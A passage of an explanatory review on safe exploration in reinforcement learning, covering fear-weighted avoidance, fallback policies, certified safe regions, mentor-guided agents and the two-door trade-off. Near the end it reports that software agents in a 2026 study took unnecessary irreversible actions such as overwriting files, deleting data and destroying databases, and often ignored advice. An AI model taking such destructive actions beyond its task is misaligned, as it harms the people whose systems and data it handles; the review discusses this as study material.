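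They also point out that large rewards cannot erase the separate memory of pain. With ω at 0.9 or 1, the agent can keep withdrawing in situations where a Q-learner with a fixed sensitivity to punishment would tend to approach the reward. However, the flexible agent is designed to lower ω, and reward can then outweigh the memory without erasing it.

The same reviewer warned that a large enough reward would lead the agent to its death, which follows from the formula. Suppose a deadly place has a learned punishment value of 100 and withdrawing has an instrumental value of 0.2. At ω = 0.42, the agent would usually approach once the instrumental value of approaching exceeded about 73. The reviewer suggested ruling out any course of action whose expected harm exceeds a fixed threshold, but the revised paper adds no such limit. Its method reduces the total pain an agent suffers while learning but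 does not guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal mistake.

### Pavlovian avoidance in anxiety

A person could be overcautious because their fear weight is always high or because it fails to fall when the world becomes predictable. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the second fault may underlie some anxiety and chronic pain. If so, patients might benefit more from learning to tell which threats they can control than from training to suppress fear in general. Their experiment didn't test this idea, because none of the participants had an anxiety disorder.

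*Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence that Pavlovian avoidance is stronger in patients. The study tested 58 healthy people and 43 people who had mood or anxiety disorders and were not taking medication for them. Participants learned when to press a button and when to hold back to win points or avoid losing them. The hardest cues required a response against instinct, such as pressing to avoid a loss. In half the blocks, participants were also at risk of an electric shock, regardless of their performance. The aim was to make people expect a shock, so only four were given in 480 trials.

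Mkrtchian and colleagues estimated how strongly the prospect of a loss held each person back from pressing. This avoidance bias was stronger in the patients overall (p = 0.042). The difference was significant under threat of shock (p = 0.006) but not when participants were safe (p = 0.17). This suggests that stress brings out the bias in vulnerable people, although the bias did not rise significantly from safe to threatening blocks within either group. Individuals' scores were also not reliably related to how anxious they said they were. Depression could also explain the difference between the groups, because 35 of the 43 patients met the criteria for major depression.

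The model used one constant bias per person for safe blocks and another for threatening ones. So it can't show whether patients' fear fades more slowly as a task becomes predictable, which is the fault Mahajan and colleagues propose.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

General surprise is a crude guide to how much caution an agent still needs, since rewards and harmless accidents can also be surprising. Engineers can instead track how uncertain the agent is about harm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* does this with SOOPER ("safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in reinforcement learning"). The agent starts with a cautious policy, learned in a simulator or from old data, that is safe but earns little reward. It also learns a new policy and uses it whenever it can do so while keeping total harm within a limit.

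Before each action, the agent carries out a check:

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < limit

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the new action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. It is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose the limit on total harm is 10, 3 has already occurred, and the agent predicts 4 more. With an uncertainty penalty of 5, the total is 12, so the agent falls back on the cautious policy. Once it has more data and the penalty drops to 2, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. It has become less cautious because it knows more, although it still predicts 4 more units of harm.

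The agent also needs a reason to collect that data, so when it practises inside its learned model of the world, it earns a bonus for trying things it is unsure about. This optimism resembles ORAC's, but the check limits what the agent may try in reality. A practice run ends as soon as the check would fail, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can do better safely. In two tasks, the number of fallbacks decreased during training.

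*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including while the agent is learning. It also bounds the regret, the total return the agent loses by not following the best safe policy from the start. Over N episodes, this bound grows as √N times a term for how much there is to learn about the world. If that term stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would raise the bound tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth.

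The proofs assume that the world responds smoothly to the agent's actions, that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the agent judges its own uncertainty correctly. The most demanding assumption is that the cautious policy is safe in every world consistent with what the agent knows at the start and, from any state, leads to no more harm than the best permitted policy would. Gentle braking, for example, is safe on a normal approach to a bend but not for a driver taking over from someone who entered it too fast. The limit applies only to the average harm.

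In tests on five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It remained safe when random disturbances did not follow a bell curve, and it reached good performance from cautious policies of varying quality. More pessimism made violations rarer but limited rewards.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car eventually earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy while keeping its cost within the limit. A cautious policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving also worked as a starting point.

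A fallback that just stops the agent is less useful. In one simulated task, an agent that braked whenever it sensed danger stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than one that switched to a cautious policy for reaching the goal. The cautious policy kept the agent near parts of the task worth learning about.

### Enlarging a safe region

A planetary rover may need a stricter guarantee than a limit on average harm, because driving onto one unsafe slope could end its mission. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes CoLSAFE-MDP, a method in which an agent starts in a small area known to be safe and enters new ground only after certifying that it is safe. The agent is given a map divided into cells and told where each move will take it, but not how safe or rewarding each cell is. It is also given a number L, the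 most that safety can change per unit of distance.

As the agent moves, it takes noisy measurements and calculates a margin of error for each cell. A new cell counts as safe if

lowest plausible safety of a certified cell − L × distance to the new cell ≥ safety threshold

The agent must also be able to reach the cell from the certified region and get back without crossing uncertified ground.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and safety can change by at most 0.08 between neighbouring cells. The agent estimates the safety of a border cell as 0.25, give or take 0.2. The lowest plausible value is 0.05, so the next cell could be as low as −0.03, which is below the threshold, and the agent stays out. After more measurements, the margin shrinks to 0.1. The lowest plausible value for the next cell is now 0.07, so the agent can enter. To speed this up, the agent visits the border cells whose safety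 it knows least about. The procedure resembles exposure in stages, except that the agent must establish that each step is safe before taking it.

Murali and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe cell. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of moves and that the final policy's return is within a fixed distance of the best possible in the safe region. With the settings in their experiments, and rewards between 0 and 1, that distance is at least 16 out of a maximum possible return of 100.

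CoLSAFE-MDP's main advantage over earlier methods is speed. The earlier methods use Gaussian processes, a statistical technique whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes the computation take about eight times as long. CoLSAFE-MDP keeps running totals for each cell and updates only those near the latest measurement, but it needs more measurements to certify the same ground.

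Murali and colleagues tested it on a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, treating slopes steeper than 29° as unsafe and generating the rewards at random.

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Cells certified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |

A 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 cells, so the last row is either wrong or missing an explanation. That makes it uncertain whether the method certified nearly three times as much ground. On a smaller artificial map, both methods avoided every unsafe cell and found similar rewards.

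Some caution remains however long the agent explores, because its margin of error includes a fixed allowance for differences between neighbouring cells. With the settings used for Mars, the agent generally cannot extend its region from ground steeper than about 25°, although slopes of up to 29° are safe. If the designer doubled L as a precaution, this limit would drop to about 22°. If L were too low, the agent could certify a dangerous slope. Even with the right value, it would never reach a safe plateau surrounded by steep ground.

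## Is there a trade-off between safety and competence that no design escapes?

Caution makes a rover less capable when it keeps the rover from crossing steep ground to reach a safe plateau. The claim that safety and competence conflict may mean only that a particular aversion makes an agent worse at its task, as fear of lava did for Prasad's agents. It may also mean that every aversion does this, which is false, since fear helped the agents in simulated traffic finish more of their drives. Or it may mean that some loss would remain even if the agent knew more. A puzzle about two doors shows that every design has some loss, but that this unavoidable loss comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as the agent learns.

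### Two doors

An agent faces two doors that look identical. One hides a fatal trap and the other a large reward. The agent can open either door or walk away.

Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability a and the right door with probability b. The agent can't observe anything that depends on where the trap is, so a and b are the same in both cases. The agent dies with probability a if the trap is on the left and with probability b if it is on the right. A rule that guarantees survival in both cases needs a = b = 0, and then the agent never finds the reward. A better learning method doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it opens a door.

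Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this trade-off the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They find that researchers get around it by assuming every mistake is recoverable, by giving the agent prior knowledge (such as the safe starting policy in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*), or by letting it ask for help.

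Warnings can give an agent enough knowledge to pursue a reward it would otherwise have to give up. Suppose there are two doors, one hiding a reward and the other a deadly trap, with equal odds of either arrangement. Each time the agent listens, it hears one growl, which comes from the trapped door 90% of the time and from the other door 10% of the time. The reward is worth 100 and death −1,000. After one growl, opening the quiet door is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the agent should walk away. If it listens again and hears a second growl from the same door, the chance of a trap behind the quiet one drops to 1 in 82. Opening the quiet door is then worth about 87, although the agent can never be certain of surviving.

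A mentor who knows where the trap is could tell the agent in one answer. A reversible test, such as pushing a door open with a long pole, could also reveal the trap, provided the agent already knows that the test is harmless.

### Why an agent can't safely try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that it is dangerous for a long-lived agent to try to learn everything eventually. They consider agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current situation, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit is optimal once it does the best it can there.

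The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation.

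The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent stops trying something, such as jumping into a canyon. Now imagine a second world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but where one more jump would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that never jumps again falls short of the optimum in that second world. Since it is supposed to become optimal in every such world, it has to keep jumping for as long as it keeps coming to canyons. Then, if each jump has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most

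(1 − ε)ⁿ

which falls to zero. With ε at 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The theorem gives no time limit, so such an agent might last a very long time. "Incapacitation" is also broad enough to cover a robot whose owner had fenced off every cliff, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it doesn't suit a chess program. The result is mainly a reason not to demand optimality everywhere.

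An agent that weighs its beliefs properly may choose to stop exploring. In one of their examples, one button always pays 0.5. Another has a 50% chance of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the uncertain button once at the start is worth about 0.59, more than the 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should never press it again. Its behavior looks just like the hot stove effect, but here the agent is right to stop exploring.

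### A pessimist with a mentor

If exploring can destroy an agent, a mentor can explore instead. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. Because the amount to learn is limited, the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 6.7% of its steps. It earned more reward than the mentor, and more than three agents designed to become optimal in every environment, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it can still walk into a danger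 it has misjudged.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a number β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose it gives 90% to a model where a bridge holds, 6% to one where the bridge collapses, and 4% to others. At β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and crosses. At β = 0.95, it also considers the collapse, so it takes another route or asks its mentor.

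To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws a model of the world and a guess about the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities. It asks if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin, or if the worst case for every option is zero. Raising β makes the worst case worse, so the agent asks more often, which makes it safer but less independent. At any β below 1, though, the probability of asking eventually falls to zero, and the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

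The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, as long as checking for it doesn't take too much computation. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. A copy of that model is identical except that reward drops to zero forever once E happens, and c is the copy's initial probability divided by w. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the original, so the copy stays plausible. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the copy into account, and because causing E is worth nothing in the copy, the agent does something else or asks. The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it.

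This protection may require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999, and such an agent would at first treat almost everything as potentially disastrous. If the agent watched the mentor for a long time beforehand, w would be higher and a lower β would be enough. The calculations are also intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

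The proof holds even if E is good. Curing a disease for the first time is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that to the mentor too. The agent can still improve on what the mentor does. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

### Asking for help less often

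A mentor's time is limited, so it matters how few questions an agent can safely ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent cannot safely ask for help on an ever smaller share of its steps. In the worst case, an agent that does so is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

Their worst case is a patchwork of situations. In each patch, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one patch doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 patches and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the patches and guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the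 agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

An agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if advice for one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent learns the pattern by asking occasional questions. It also asks whenever its situation is too unlike any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. It still makes mistakes in familiar situations, but they can't be very dangerous. Over longer and longer lifetimes, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

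The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in a single life where some choices can never be undone. Over T steps, their bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would need about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. With ten features, it would take 10²² steps before the bound fell to one question in ten. The method also relies on recognizing unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do.

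Such an agent has no inborn fear of anything in particular, but it is generally wary of the unfamiliar. That wariness can also overgeneralize, and the agent would then keep asking about situations it could handle.

In Liaw and Plaut (2025), *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent's only prior information is that acting has a positive reward in the most familiar situation and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. If extreme situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss.

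Even a cautious agent can do badly when every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. Acting might earn 1 every time or −999 every time. Trying once could lose 999, while never trying could mean missing out on 1,000 in total, which is the same trade-off as in the two-door problem. If some situations are familiar, the agent can do better by acting only within a trusted region around them, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. If situations are drawn from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step under this strategy falls to zero.

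Language-model agents have been poor at knowing when to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), published in April, before the current generation of models, gave agents tasks that were missing some necessary information. The agents passed 75–89% of tasks when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training helped one fairly small model ask better questions and complete more tasks.

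Agents also have to use the answers they get. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), software agents could consult a stronger model. Poor checking was the main cause of 70 failures when consultations were timed at random and 26 when they were well timed. But in 58% of all the failures that remained with good timing, the agent failed mainly because it ignored the advice.

### Keeping a way back

An agent can also explore on its own if it avoids places it can't return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a plan safe at level δ if the agent, when recalled, could get home with a probability of at least δ. An agent can get stuck even if it knows that a way home exists, because the way back may be to the left on one plausible map and straight up on another. Checking exactly whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large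 problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although it rules out some safe plans.

A simulated rover explored two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

| Required chance of getting home | Information gained |
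|---|---|
| 100% | Exploration impossible |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. A strict requirement more than doubled what it learned, and a looser one multiplied that amount by almost five. These figures come from one stretch of terrain and measure only how much the rover learned. An owner with a single expensive rover would probably not accept a 30% chance of losing it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later method that gives similar guarantees with less computation by enlarging a safe region, as CoLSAFE-MDP does.

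Whether an action can be reversed is an imperfect guide to whether it is safe. If one door leads to a reward and another to a trap, and neither opens from the inside, a rule against irreversible actions forbids entering either.

### When caution makes an agent more capable

The rover learned more with a safety rule because getting stuck would have ended its exploration. An aversion can also shorten the search for a good policy. For example, a maze might have ten junctions, each with four exits, one of them fatal. A beginner who chooses at random would get through all ten in only 5.6% of attempts. With an inborn aversion to the fatal exits, it would get through every time, so it would have about 18 times as many complete runs to learn from. The number of routes to compare would also drop from about a million to 59,000.

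The advantage disappears if the aversion also covers an exit on the best route, because the agent will then never find that route, however much it practices. The advantage also shrinks as the agent becomes skilled, which is why fear could only reduce the reward that Prasad's agents earned.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that almost every unsafe action its agents took was unnecessary for the task, and that 75% of these actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. An aversion limited to these unsafe actions should reduce competence very little. But programmers overwrite files all the time, so an aversion to every overwrite would make an agent nearly useless for programming. Relying on agents to repair the damage looks unwise, because agents that noticed their first mistake recovered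 about as often as those that didn't.

### Do the theorems apply to animals?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem has little bearing on animals, because no animal is guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every computable world, and any animal would die of old age long before it could. The two-door argument does apply to animals, because it requires only that the animal be unable to tell the doors apart.

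Natural selection can supply the missing warning, as with deer born wary of thick cover, provided the danger stays in the same place. Many animals also have something like a mentor. Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching other monkeys, without any risk of a bite. Cohen and colleagues point out that human parents spend years arranging a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable and exploring might lead to a broken arm but should not lead to a broken neck.

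Plaut and colleagues mention that agents can also learn from serious but non-fatal harm, which their model leaves out. Someone who survives food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards, but this protects them from a deadlier meal only if the fear spreads beyond the dish that made them ill.
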